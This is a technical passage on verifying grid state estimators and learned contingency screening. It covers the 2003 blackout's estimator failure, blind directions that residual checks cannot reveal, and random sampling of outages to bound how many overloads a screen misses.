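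In the model, the two lines must share the power equally. The best fit puts 333 megawatts on each, with a J of 800, and line A's meter has the largest normalised residual, at 28. The program discards that meter's reading and solves again. Now each line carries 300 megawatts, J is zero, and the estimate no longer shows the overload. An alarm on the raw reading may still alert staff, but contingency analysis will start from 300 megawatts. The discarded reading is the only sign of the overload left in the estimator. Operators should therefore keep a list of discarded readings and check any meter that appears on it repeatedly, especially if several rejected meters are close together.

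Several bad readings at once also weaken the tests. Jolotia and Pareek shifted every reading at six randomly chosen buses and on the lines attached to them by eight standard deviations in random directions. With both bad-data tests running, the average error in the estimated angles rose to between 2.5 and 12.7 times its normal value, depending on the network. Four alternative methods designed to resist bad data solved at most one case in a hundred. A fifth, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals instead of squared residuals, solved nearly all of them.

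### Experience in control rooms

MISO's state estimator was clearly failing on 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin reported that at 12:15 MISO's operators detected that it was not producing a correct result. According to the final report of the US-Canadian investigation, the mismatch arose because the model still showed an Indiana line as in service when it was out. While fixing this, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and then forgot to switch it back on.

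Someone noticed at about 14:40 that the program was idle. By then a tree contact had tripped another line, Stuart–Atlanta in Ohio, and the estimator failed to solve because it did not have that line's change in status either. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the program could not assess conditions for most of the period from 12:37 to 15:34. It considered the computer failures and tree contacts at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy more important causes of the blackout. Still, the case illustrates two of the criteria. The mismatch revealed the wrong line status, and a limit on the time since the last solution would have revealed the idle program within minutes.

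Estimators still stop working fairly often. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counted 220 reported failures of energy management systems over three years, of which 103 were losses of the state estimator or real-time contingency analysis. None of the 220 led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. Reported losses of the two tools fell by 60 per cent between 2018 and 2020, but a new reporting standard probably explains much of this, because companies took it to mean they no longer had to report partial failures. These figures include only failures that people knew about, so they would omit an estimator that ran all day with a wrong breaker status.

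The joint study of nine control rooms (FERC, 2021) examined how operators measure data quality and confidence in their tools, but it also dealt mainly with failures that staff can see. It reported that redundant systems and data had prepared operators for limited problems, but that they needed alternative tools and data sources for losses of more than two hours. It also recommended procedures to verify that network models are accurate and consistent. Such verification is the best protection against errors that leave no residual.

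In the August 2021 presentation of the study, FERC and ERO Enterprise asked operators at what point they can no longer rely on the estimator's solution and need another way to assess the grid, but did not give them a limit. They also asked how operators tell a data problem from a model problem. In the example of the two parallel lines, a wrong breaker status looks exactly like a bad meter on line A, and more statistics on the same readings will not show which it is. The operator has to get the breaker's position from another source, if necessary by telephoning the substation.

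## Checking a learned state estimator

A conventional state estimator produces most of its warnings while it searches for a solution. A learned estimator does not search, so it produces none of these warnings, and an R3 procedure that relied on convergence would always pass it. Engineers can recreate several of the warnings outside the tool, but nearly all of them miss one kind of error.

### From readings to a state in one pass

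*Bayesian State Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems via Deep Learning* (Mestav, Luengo-Rozas and Tong, 2018) describes a typical learned state estimator, designed for distribution networks, the local networks that deliver power to customers and have few real-time meters. The method first learns from smart meter records how much power customers tend to draw or feed in at each bus. It then samples many combinations of these values, solves the network equations for each and adds meter noise, which gives pairs of a known state and the readings it would produce. Training adjusts a neural network until its output is, on average, as close as possible to the known states. In operation, the trained neural network computes voltages from the meter readings in one pass through a fixed series of calculations.

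The output that minimises the average squared error is the conditional mean,

x̂(z) = E[x | z],

which is the average of all the states that could have produced the readings z, weighted by how likely each is according to the training data. This average exists however few readings there are. Suppose two lines feed a town, and the only meter measures their total inflow of 150 megawatts. A conventional estimator has no unique solution. If the first line carried about 60 per cent of the total in the training data, the learned tool's estimate is 90 megawatts on the first line and 60 on the second. The two flows add up to the right total, and nothing on the screen shows that the split comes from past habit and not from a meter.

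### The in-context study of October 2026

Jolotia and Pareek also tested a learned estimator in their experiments with removed and corrupted meters on simulated grids. It uses a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on artificial tables to predict one column from the others. The model is not retrained for the grid. Each request gives it a table of 500 past snapshots, with the readings and the state that weighted least squares estimated at the time, followed by the current readings. The model predicts each bus voltage and each angle difference along a line in a single pass. It does not use the network equations or the meters' error sizes. The network's connections are used only afterwards, to convert the angle differences into angles.

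Jolotia and Pareek tested two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, under meter loss, noise and bad data on transmission grids of 30 and 118 buses and on a 33-bus feeder. They ran 100 estimates for each condition. As a baseline they used each bus's average over the past snapshots, because an estimator that cannot beat this average is useless.

| Condition | Weighted least squares | In-context estimator |
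|---|---|---|
| All meters working | Smaller angle errors | Voltage error 0.69–1.05 times that of least squares, angle error 1.46–2.03 times |
| Half the meters or fewer, 30 and 118 buses | No estimate | Always an estimate, with an error below the baseline's |
| No readings at or next to one bus, 33-bus feeder | Angles worse than the baseline | Angles better than the baseline |
| Readings at six buses shifted by eight standard deviations | Angle error 2.5–12.7 times normal | Angle error 1.8–5.0 times normal |

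The learned estimator often did better than the conventional program. Its accuracy declined gradually as meters went missing, whereas on the two transmission grids the conventional program solved every case with three-quarters of the meters and none with half. When all readings at up to eight well-connected buses were missing, the learned estimator's angle error was at most 4.4 times its value with all meters working. The conventional program can also fail without warning, as it did on the 33-bus feeder. More meter noise degraded both methods about equally.

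But the accuracy of the learned answers varied widely. With all meters in service, their error was 2 to 9 per cent of the error from a table of historical averages. With 5 per cent of the meters left, it was 25 to 77 per cent, so in the worst case the tool was only slightly better than the table. Good and poor answers have the same format, whereas when the conventional program failed to solve, staff at least knew that they had lost too many meters.

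The test conditions also favored the learned tool. Jolotia and Pareek drew the past and current snapshots from the same range of loads, so the history was always relevant. When they removed a meter, they also removed its column from the history, which gave the model exact information about what was missing. A model with fixed inputs would receive a fill value instead. A simple linear regression on the same 500 snapshots came within a factor of 1.6 of the foundation models on voltage and beat them on angles in the two smaller grids. Much of the learned tool's advantage over least squares when meters are scarce therefore probably comes from having relevant past snapshots, and it would shrink on a day unlike any in the history.

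In a separate comparison on 14-bus and 70-bus feeders, both models had lower voltage errors than least squares and a published graph neural network. Least squares had converged on only 227 of the 500 past snapshots, so the table in this comparison contained true states, which no control room has.

### Putting the estimate back into the equations

The most direct check uses the estimated voltages and angles to calculate what every meter should read, then compares the results with the telemetry. It works for any learned estimator and doesn't require access to the estimator's internals. It requires a current network model, which helps reveal errors after switching. If the learned tool still reflects the old configuration, its estimate will usually conflict with readings near the change.

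Engineers should compare the results in megawatts as well as in degrees. If a short line carries 1,000 megawatts per degree of angle difference, an error of 0.1 degrees changes the calculated flow by 100 megawatts. Average angle errors that look tiny in a supplier's report may therefore hide an overload. Engineers can also check bus mismatches at substations with no load or generation, which requires no meter.

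The usual limit on J, the weighted sum of squared residuals, does not carry over. That limit assumes that the program chose the state with the smallest J, and a learned estimator does not. If d is the difference between the learned estimate and the least-squares estimate, then for linear equations

J(learned) = J(least squares) + dᵀGd,

where G is the matrix that the conventional program builds from the meters' positions and accuracy. The last term is never negative, so the learned estimate always has an equal or higher J, even when it is the more accurate of the two.

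In the earlier example of three meters reading 100, 102 and 130 megawatts, least squares gave 110.7 with a J of 140.7. Suppose a learned tool gives 101, having in effect ignored the faulty third meter. Its J is higher, at 210.8, even though its estimate is much better. Its residuals are −1, +1 and +29, which clearly show that the third meter is the outlier. Now suppose the meters read 100, 102 and 101, and the tool gives 120. Its residuals are −20, −18 and −19, and its J is 271, compared with 0.5 for least squares. A high J for both estimates suggests a problem with the data or the network model, while a high J for the learned estimate alone suggests a problem with the tool. The comparison works best after the conventional program has removed bad readings.

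Residuals also do little to show which of two learned models is more accurate. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, compared nine estimators on eight simulated grids, with large errors in 15 per cent of the readings. On the 9-bus grid, a plain neural network had a mean squared error of 0.00002 and a residual measure of 0.17. The paper's own model, which solves an optimisation problem inside a neural network, had a residual measure of only 0.000002 but a mean squared error 43 times as large. On a 136-bus grid, the paper's model had a slightly lower residual measure than a graph neural network, 0.0068 against 0.0091, but its mean squared error was about 400 times as large.

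Ding and colleagues treat low residuals as a sign that an estimate is close to the true state, but their own results give good reason to doubt this. An accurate estimate should disagree with faulty readings, so its residuals should not be close to zero. Training can also adjust the weights in the residual measure, J, so it can lower J by giving less weight to readings that the model fits badly. An operator should calculate J outside the tool, with fixed weights based on the accuracy of the meters.

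In a better test, engineers withhold one meter's reading at a time, run the estimator on the rest and compare its estimate with the withheld reading. A single pass through the ordinary neural networks in Ding and colleagues' tests took about a tenth of a millisecond on the largest grid, so 500 runs would take well under a second. The test works only for models that can accept a missing reading, and it cannot check the estimate of a flow that has no meter.

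### The error that residuals cannot show

Suppose the readings depend on the state through linear equations, so that the residuals of an estimate x are z − Hx. Let v be any change in the state for which Hv = 0. Then

z − H(x + v) = z − Hx − Hv = z − Hx.

If Hv = 0 for a nonzero v, then v is a blind direction of the meters. The estimates x and x + v have the same residuals, so they have the same J and the same result in any other test that uses only the residuals. Multiplying v by any number still gives Hv = 0, so the error can be any size, and a stricter limit on the residuals does not help.

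In the town example, the state is the two line flows, and the only meter measures their sum, so H = [1 1]. Suppose each line has a limit of 100 megawatts. A factory on the second line's side of town has started a new process, and the true flows are 40 and 110 megawatts.

| | First line (MW) | Second line (MW) | Metered total (MW) | Residual (MW) | Over the 100 MW limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
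| Learned estimate | 90 | 60 | 150 | 0 | Neither |
| True state | 40 | 110 | 150 | 0 | Second line |

The truth differs from the estimate by v = (−50, +50), but Hv = −50 + 50 = 0, so the residual check gives the estimate a perfect score. The alarm processor compares 60 with 100 and raises no alarm, and contingency analysis starts from the wrong flows.

The equations of a real network are nonlinear, and H describes only small changes around one state, but the problem remains. Mestav and colleagues warn that in an unobservable network, a small fitting error does not imply a small estimation error, even without noise.

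Losing meters can improve the residual score while making the estimates less accurate. On a 39-bus grid, Ding and colleagues removed most of the readings from a physics-informed network, a type of estimator whose training penalises violations of the network equations. Its residual score fell by 95 per cent, while its mean squared error rose by about a third. They suggest that the network had overfitted the noise in the full set of readings. A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall is that the score adds up the mismatches between estimates and readings, so fewer readings give a smaller total.

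A separate observability calculation closes much of this gap, because it depends on the positions of the meters and not on the estimate. Engineers build H from the meters now in service and the current switch positions, then find every v for which Hv = 0. If v = 0 is the only solution, the network is observable. Otherwise, the program can check each displayed quantity separately instead of giving only a general warning. The meters determine a flow only if none of the solutions changes it. In the example, v changes both line flows but not their total, so the display can show the total as measured and mark the two line flows as estimates from past patterns.

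This calculation should include only real, working meters. Suppose an engineer adds an assumed value of 90 megawatts for the first line, with a standard deviation of 40 megawatts. The network is then formally observable, with no blind direction. But the true flow of 40 megawatts is only 1.25 standard deviations from the assumed value, so the residual test still has almost no power to distinguish the true state from the wrong one.

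*Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) offers a way to grade such weak cases using Fisher information, a measure of how much can be learned from the readings about each part of the state. The inverse of the Fisher information gives the Cramér-Rao bound, the lowest variance any unbiased estimator can achieve.

For meters with normally distributed errors, the Fisher information is the matrix G. If only the total is metered, G has no inverse and the Cramér-Rao bound on each line's flow is infinite. With the assumed value added, the bound for the first line is a standard deviation of 40 megawatts, which staff can compare with the distance to the limit. A learned estimator may have a smaller error than the bound on ordinary days because it is biased towards past patterns, but that bias causes the error on the day the factory changes its demand.

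### Running a conventional estimator in parallel

A conventional estimator that runs beside the learned one provides convergence, observability and residual tests, and a second estimate of every flow. In the example of the town, the conventional estimator's failure to find a unique solution is the warning staff need. The procedure should therefore treat a missing comparison as a sign of lower quality. If the software skips the comparison when the conventional estimator fails, staff lose this check whenever there are too few meters.

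Computing time is rarely a good reason to leave the conventional estimator out of the check. In Ding and colleagues' tests on a 1,354-bus grid, the conventional robust estimator took 3.6 seconds per estimate, and their own model took 0.35 seconds. Large control rooms have bigger networks, but a Real-time Assessment is due only every 30 minutes, and most of these control rooms already run a state estimator every few minutes.

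Agreement between the learned and conventional estimators is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share errors. Both receive the same telemetry and often the same switch positions. The learned estimator may also have been trained on the conventional one's output, as in Jolotia and Pareek's main tests, where the 500 past states were least-squares estimates. If the network model had the wrong impedance for a line throughout that period, the past states would contain the resulting error and both estimates would share it.

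Another arrangement uses the learned estimate as the starting guess for the conventional program. The final answer then comes with the usual signals, and if a poor guess stops the program from converging, staff will see that it has failed. *Graph Neural Network-Assisted Methods for Resolving State Estimator Divergence* (Yildiz, Abur and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which unreported changes in the network can make a conventional estimator diverge. It uses a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of the grid, to help resolve the divergence. An operator that has to defend its R3 criteria can justify this kind of arrangement more easily than a learned estimator alone.

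### The spread of several models

Engineers can also train several models on different samples of the archive, or from different random starting points, and measure how far their estimates differ. A wide spread is a good reason to doubt the estimates, but a narrow spread is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because models trained on the same archive tend to fill gaps in the same way. Five models that all learned the 60:40 split might estimate the second line's flow at 58 to 62 megawatts when the true flow is 110.

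Lin, Palensky and Vergara (2026), in *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching*, measured how often learned estimators' uncertainty ranges contain the true value. They simulated a 33-bus feeder using three years of recorded demand and solar output from Australian homes, and tested 1,000 snapshots in each of 12 settings. One estimator used dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each run and takes the variation between runs as the uncertainty. Its nominal 90 per cent ranges contained the true power at a bus only 37 to 56 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 72 to 78 per cent for a network trained to generate whole distributions, but its ranges were still too narrow.

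Given these figures, an operator should measure the coverage of a spread on archived cases before using it as an indicator. The figures come from dropout, a substitute for separately trained models that takes less computation, so they do not establish how a true ensemble would perform.

Lin and colleagues' method learns only how much power customers are likely to draw or feed in. The program uses the network equations, switch positions and current readings when it draws each sample, then runs a full power-flow calculation on every sample. The method's ranges contained the true value in 87.0 to 87.7 per cent of cases, compared with the 88.2 per cent that 100 perfect samples would give. On a larger feeder from Iowa, with only 197 days of training data, that share fell to 81 per cent.

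Such a range shows the uncertainty in a blind direction better than a spread of single estimates does. If the first line's share had varied around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the flow on the second would have a standard deviation of 15 megawatts and a 90 per cent range of 35 to 85 megawatts. Staff would at least see that the split cannot be determined from the meters. But the range would still exclude 110 megawatts, and the calculated chance of exceeding the limit would be only about 0.4 per cent, because the history does not include the factory's new demand.

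### Physics-informed estimators and changes in the network

A physics-informed estimator may give physically wrong answers, even if its supplier says it cannot. In the most common design, the physics is only a penalty during training, so nothing in the finished model forces a new estimate to satisfy the equations. A larger penalty may not help. When Ding and colleagues increased the weight on physics a hundredfold, the residuals of three such networks stayed high on all four grids they tried. Even an estimate that satisfies every equation can be wrong along a blind direction.

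The penalty can still make a tool more accurate. *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2025) compared physics-informed neural networks with ordinary ones on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. On ordinary load patterns in the larger grid, the physics-informed network's average error was about 83 per cent lower. When an attacker falsified the power readings at one bus, it was up to 93 per cent lower on the small grid and 76 per cent lower on the large one. The study kept the grids' connections fixed, so its results do not cover switching. Accuracy also fell when a short circuit occurred far from the location used in training.

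Tests that do change the network give much worse results. TAPINE is a physics-informed estimator from 2026 that its developers describe as topology-adaptive. It was trained on 11 configurations of a feeder, each differing by one pair of switch operations. According to Jolotia and Pareek, its voltage error was 19 times as large on configurations with two pairs of operations and 35 times as large with three, until its developers retrained it. The in-context estimator's error varied by a factor of at most 1.2 across the same sets, but it had 500 past snapshots from every configuration, which an operator would not have just after an unusual outage.

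*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a final layer forces the estimate to be consistent with the reconfigured network. In a test on a 14-bus network, the estimator's voltage error also increased with the number of reconfigurations. The final layer needs the correct configuration, so a wrong switch position would make the estimate consistent with the wrong network.

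Kumar, Jhari and colleagues (2026), in *IP-GNO*, warn that a single switching action can "silently invalidate" a graph-based model. They built the physics into the structure of their estimator, trained it on a 33-bus feeder and tested it on four feeders outside its training data, which is a harder test than switching. Its voltage error was 8.7 to 41.1 times as large as when they trained it on each feeder directly. The average error was 2.2 to 3.8 per cent of nominal voltage, a large part of the usual 5 per cent tolerance. They recommend treating the output as a rough screening estimate or an initial guess.

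Some of the competing models failed in ways that a simple range check would catch. One gave average voltage errors of more than 13 times the nominal value. The better model's errors were harder to detect. In one typical case on a 2,522-bus network, its estimates followed the shape of the true voltages but were 3 to 4 per cent too low over most of the network. Such an error would make a voltage 7 per cent above nominal appear to be within the limit.

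Kumar and colleagues also added random errors of up to 30 per cent to the load readings, and the voltage error rose by less than 1 per cent. This could mean that the model is robust to noise or, as they point out, that it hardly responds to the loads. A supplier's noise test is therefore weak evidence on its own. Engineers can tell which explanation is right by raising one load at a time, calculating how the voltages should change and comparing that with the change in the model's output.

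Most of these experiments used distribution feeders, which have fewer meters than the transmission networks that TOP-010 covers, so transmission networks probably lose observability less often than the test feeders did. But switching is routine on transmission networks, so evidence from a network with a fixed topology is not enough to approve a tool.

One response is to keep the network's configuration out of the trained model, as Lin and colleagues do. Their method kept its accuracy and coverage on seven reconfigured versions of the 33-bus feeder, and updating the equations took less than two seconds. Two conventional learned estimators trained on the original version did well when the only readings were of total power entering the feeder. When voltage readings were added, their error was up to about 14 per cent higher than it was after retraining, which took about a minute for each configuration.

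Other designs adapt the model after the network changes. In *Meta-Learning Enhanced Physics-Informed Graph Attention Convolutional Network*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the model on many configurations so that it needs only a short round of further training for a new one. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) derives an upper limit on the estimation error as a function of the change in the network. This limit could serve as a criterion under R3 if it proved tight enough on the operator's own grid.

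Any design that retrains after a change must first detect it. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) uses a separate neural network to identify the current configuration from the meter readings, on a 240-node system with 84 possible configurations. If the result matches the configuration in use, the estimator runs as before. Otherwise, the software simulates 3,600 new cases and adjusts the estimator. The identifying network can make an error without any warning, and the estimator would then continue with a model of the wrong configuration. An operator should compare the identified configuration with the reported switch positions, and mark the state estimate as doubtful while the two disagree or the retraining is still running.

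## Checking learned contingency screening by sampling

Staff can check an estimated flow against a meter, but no meter can measure the flow after an outage that has not happened. They can check a contingency screen only against the full calculation that the screen is meant to avoid. If the screen wrongly skips an outage, nobody runs that calculation, and the display looks the same as if the outage were harmless. Running the full calculation on a random sample of outages shows how often this happens.

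### Why operators screen outages

A full power-flow study removes the lost equipment from the network model and solves the equations again. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds per study on a 300-bus test grid. At that speed, studying 3,000 single outages would take 36 seconds, but studying all of the roughly 4.5 million possible pairs would take 15 hours. Studies of a large real network take longer, and an operator may want to repeat them for every proposed change in generation.

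The traditional screen uses line outage distribution factors, which give the share of a lost line's flow that moves to each remaining line. If line A carries 400 megawatts and its factor for line B is 0.6, losing A adds 240 megawatts to B. If B already carries 500 megawatts and its limit is 700, the screen predicts 740 and keeps the outage for full study. The calculation is fast because it treats the network as linear. According to *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026), screens that rely on the usual linear approximation cannot accurately represent voltage magnitudes, losses or limits on apparent power.

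A learned screen replaces the factors with a model trained on earlier studies. It may predict the flows after each outage, or only whether the outage is dangerous.

### Setting the threshold with a random sample

Manoharan, of the Electric Power Research Institute, designed Audited Selective Verification to work even when the screen is poor. The operator chooses a confidence level and a budget, the highest acceptable share of skipped outages that would overload a line. On each run, the fast model gives every outage a danger score. The program then draws a random sample from the whole list, regardless of score, and runs full studies on it.

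The program uses these results to choose a threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts how many of the sampled outages scoring at or below it caused an overload, then calculates an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) upper confidence limit for the overload rate among all outages at or below that threshold. It starts with the candidate that skips the fewest outages and moves up, stopping the first time the limit exceeds the budget. Every outage scoring above the last accepted threshold gets a full study.

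Suppose a utility has 3,000 outages on its list, samples 300, and sets a budget of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

| Outages the threshold would skip | Sampled among them | Overloads found | Upper limit | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 3.0% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 3.1% | Yes |
| 2,500 | 250 | 5 | 4.2% | Yes |
| 2,800 | 280 | 11 | 6.4% | No |

The program accepts the threshold that skips 2,500 outages and studies the other 500, of which 50 were already in the sample. The sample also included 250 outages below the threshold, so the program runs 750 full studies in all, a quarter of the list. The remaining 2,250 outages get no study. The 5 per cent budget applies to all 2,500 outages below the threshold, including the 250 in the sample. If all the overloads were among the unstudied outages, the overload rate among them could reach 5/(1 − 0.1), or 5.6 per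 cent.

The guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of the fast model, because the scores only determine which outages the program proposes to skip. If the model gives low scores to dangerous outages, the random sample tends to contain some of them, the upper limit rises, and the program studies more outages. With a useless model, the program usually studies nearly every outage. The guarantee also does not depend on past data, because each run draws a new sample from present conditions.

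The guarantee holds even when the program tries several thresholds. Any single threshold whose true rate is over budget has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The program tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it can accept an over-budget threshold only if the first over-budget one in the order passes. The chance of accepting any over-budget threshold is therefore also at most 5 per cent.

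Testing the strictest threshold first can make the program stop immediately when the screen is learned. If every outage has a different score and every score is a candidate threshold, the strictest one skips only one outage, and the sample below it is far too small to pass. A linear screen may avoid this by giving the same lowest score to every outage with no predicted overload. For a learned screen, engineers should choose a short list of candidate thresholds from the scores before drawing the sample, starting with one that would skip several hundred outages.

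The guarantee also assumes that the sample is random and drawn without knowledge of which outages cause overloads, so engineers cannot reuse a set of familiar test cases. The full study must be correct as well. If the network model has a breaker in the wrong position, the sampled studies contain the same error, so the sample will not reveal it.

Manoharan's guarantee covers only thermal overloads, in which a line carries more than its rating. It excludes voltage and reactive power limits, as well as outages that split the network. A full power-flow study also describes only the settled state after an outage. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*, describe rare cases in which the disturbance during a fault overloads distant lines or transformers, and the overload persists after the faulted line returns to service. A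 power-flow study can miss these cases. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) presents a screen for such disturbances but describes it as estimating exposure to overloads "rather than certifying network security".

### How many outages to sample

If a share p of the skipped outages would cause overloads, the chance of finding none in n random cases is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit when the sample contains no overloads:

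upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 19 cases and no overloads, the limit is 14.6 per cent, which is within a budget of 15 per cent. A budget of 1 per cent requires 299 cases with no overloads. A single overload in the sample raises the number of cases required by more than half.

| Budget | Cases needed if none causes an overload | Cases needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
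| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers count only sampled outages below the threshold. If the threshold skips 80 per cent of the list, engineers need to sample about 374 outages from the whole list to expect 299 below it. The binomial formula is slightly cautious for a finite list, because the program never draws the same outage twice.

The confidence level applies to each run separately. An operator that runs the screen every five minutes and wants 95 per cent confidence in all 288 of a day's runs at once can divide the 5 per cent error allowance by 288. For a 5 per cent budget, this raises the minimum sample from 59 to 169.

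Manoharan's experiments used 90 per cent confidence, which requires only 15 clean cases for a 15 per cent budget. But the program tried eight sample sizes on each run and kept the one with the lowest total cost. Correcting for that choice raised the minimum to 27 clean cases.

### Tests on three grids

Manoharan tested the method on public models with 118, 300 and 1,354 buses. The line ratings kept each grid secure against any single outage at normal load, with some margin. The tests then created congestion by scaling the loads with random variation while generation followed only partly. The table shows how much of the list the program studied under three budgets.

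| Grid | Outages per run | Share causing overloads | Studied, 15% budget | Studied, 5% budget | Studied, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 buses | about 268 | 4% | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 buses | about 1,749 | 34% | 47% | 53% | 76% |

With a 15 per cent budget, the method ran 29 to 75 per cent fewer full studies than a complete check, and at most 1.2 per cent of the unstudied outages caused overloads. The paper gives two figures for the share of outages studied on the largest grid, 47 and 23 per cent, but only 47 per cent fits its stated range of savings. The savings shrink quickly as the budget tightens. With a 1 per cent budget, the method had to study every outage on the two smaller grids because their outage lists were too short to supply a large enough sample.

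A guarantee with 90 per cent confidence should fail in no more than 10 per cent of runs. Manoharan checked this by dividing the cases into thousands of groups of about 1,000 outages each. The overload rate among unstudied outages exceeded the budget in 5.8 per cent of groups on the 118-bus grid and in none on the other two grids.

Thresholds set on past data did far worse. Manoharan chose the highest threshold that would have met the 15 per cent budget on earlier cases, which amounts to split conformal prediction applied to danger scores, and kept it as loads rose. This threshold stayed within the budget on the 300-bus grid. On the other two grids, 50 to 86 per cent of the skipped outages caused overloads, because the new cases under heavier loading were no longer interchangeable with the past ones.

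Adjusting the threshold after each result helped, but the overload rate on the 1,354-bus grid still could not fall below about 50 per cent. Under stress, 97 per cent of the outages that caused overloads there had the lowest score, which indicates no overload, so no threshold could separate them from safe outages with the same score.

Adding a 10 per cent safety margin to the plain linear screen did not help either. On the 1,354-bus grid, 33.5 per cent of the outages that the screen skipped caused overloads without the margin, and 33.6 per cent did with it. Studying the highest-scoring 47 per cent of outages reduced the figure to 6.8 per cent, while Audited Selective Verification reached 1.1 per cent with the same number of studies. Audited Selective Verification probably did better because the sample led the program to run more of its studies when the grid was stressed, whereas the fixed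 share spread them evenly.

Manoharan also replaced the 300-bus grid's usual dispatch with a program that minimised generation cost without considering outages. The share of outages causing overloads rose from 30 to 61 per cent. With a threshold set under the old dispatch, the rate was 16.6 per cent, slightly over the budget. The sampling method kept the rate at 4.3 per cent but required studying 84 per cent of the outages.

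The fast model in all these tests was a linear approximation, not a neural network. The guarantee still holds for a learned screen because the proof assumes nothing about how the scores are produced, but a learned screen may not give the same savings, which depend on how well the scores separate dangerous outages from harmless ones. If a supplier's tool lists outages to study without giving scores, an operator can still sample the outages it left out and calculate the limit directly.

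### The overload rate and N-1 security

Operators usually aim for N-1 security, meaning the grid can withstand the loss of any single element. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, call this the primary operational standard. A low overload rate among skipped outages does not establish N-1 security, because one dangerous outage makes the grid insecure. Manoharan says the method does not guarantee that each skipped outage is safe and should not replace a complete check where policy requires one.

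In the earlier example, the screen passed 200 of 3,000 outages to the conventional program and skipped the other 2,800. If exactly one of the skipped outages would cause an overload, a random sample of 299 of them has only a 10.7 per cent chance of including it. A sample with no overloads would support a budget of 1 per cent, which still allows 28 of the 2,800 to cause overloads.

A budget can also be too easy to meet. On the 300-bus grid, only 4 per cent of all outages caused overloads, so a tool that skipped the entire list would have met a 15 per cent budget on average. Real operators try to keep the grid secure against every outage on their list, so the share that cause overloads should be even lower in normal operation. The budget therefore needs to be well below the overload rate for the whole list, or meeting it will show almost nothing about how well the screen works.

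Operators should also estimate the share of dangerous outages that the screen misses. In the worked example, five of the 250 sampled outages below the threshold caused overloads, so about 45 of the 2,250 unstudied ones probably would too. If the full studies above the threshold found 150 more, the screen would be missing about 45 of 200 dangerous outages, more than a fifth, even though it met its 5 per cent budget.

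For single outages, it is often simplest to study them all. A Real-time Assessment is due every 30 minutes, and full studies can run in parallel. Even if each study took half a second, 3,000 of them would take 25 minutes on one processor and less than two minutes on 16. Sampling is more useful for pairs of outages, for frequent checks between complete ones, and for judging a screen that the operator already uses.

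Manoharan suggests that operators always study a short list of high-impact outages, whatever their scores. Operators can also sample the skipped outages in shuffled order, repeating none until all are covered. Sampling 299 outages per run, with one run every five minutes, would cover 2,800 outages in 50 minutes if the screen kept skipping the same ones. Each study would reflect conditions at the time it ran, so an outage that was harmless at the start of the cycle could be dangerous by the end.

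Random sampling is still a good criterion for R3 because it can detect errors that neither the screen nor a count of the contingencies analysed would reveal.

### How other learned screens measure their misses

Many papers on learned screens report a measure that does not show how many dangerous outages the model missed. Salako, Osikomaiya and Olamiju (2026), in *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening*, sorted outages into safe, moderate and severe. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.97 on a 30-bus grid and 0.86 on a 14-bus grid. F1 combines recall, the share of dangerous outages that the model catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. A model scores 0.86 if it misses a quarter of the dangerous outages and gives no false warnings, or if it misses none and a quarter of its warnings are false. Salako and colleagues also found that balancing the classes in the training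 data improved recall but could add false warnings.

Their definition of severity has a further weakness, because its line-loading term adds up the squared loading of every line, so many busy lines can outweigh one overloaded line. Suppose one outage leaves ten lines at 90 per cent of their limits, while another leaves one at 120 per cent and nine at 50. The sums are 8.1 and 3.7, so the first outage ranks as more severe, although only the second causes an overload. A model could reproduce this ranking perfectly and still drop the outage that causes the overload. Training labels should therefore record whether any single limit is exceeded. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that keeping every outage with even one constraint marginally at its limit avoids misses, but keeps more outages than necessary.

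Average errors in predicted flows can be equally misleading. *PhyPro-FM* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares models that predict the whole network state after an outage. On a 3,012-bus grid, one of them, GridSFM, had an average flow error of 0.178 units, but its worst error in each case averaged 22.7 units. If a unit is 100 megawatts, as is usual, these are 18 and 2,270 megawatts. Lines with very low impedance contribute to the large errors because their calculated flows are the most sensitive to angle errors. The paper's own model calculates flows on those lines from the power balance at one end, and its worst error in each case averaged about 6 megawatts. The paper does not report how many overloads either model missed.

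*Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports a recall of 98 per cent for voltage violations with one to three elements out of service, on grids of up to 300 buses.

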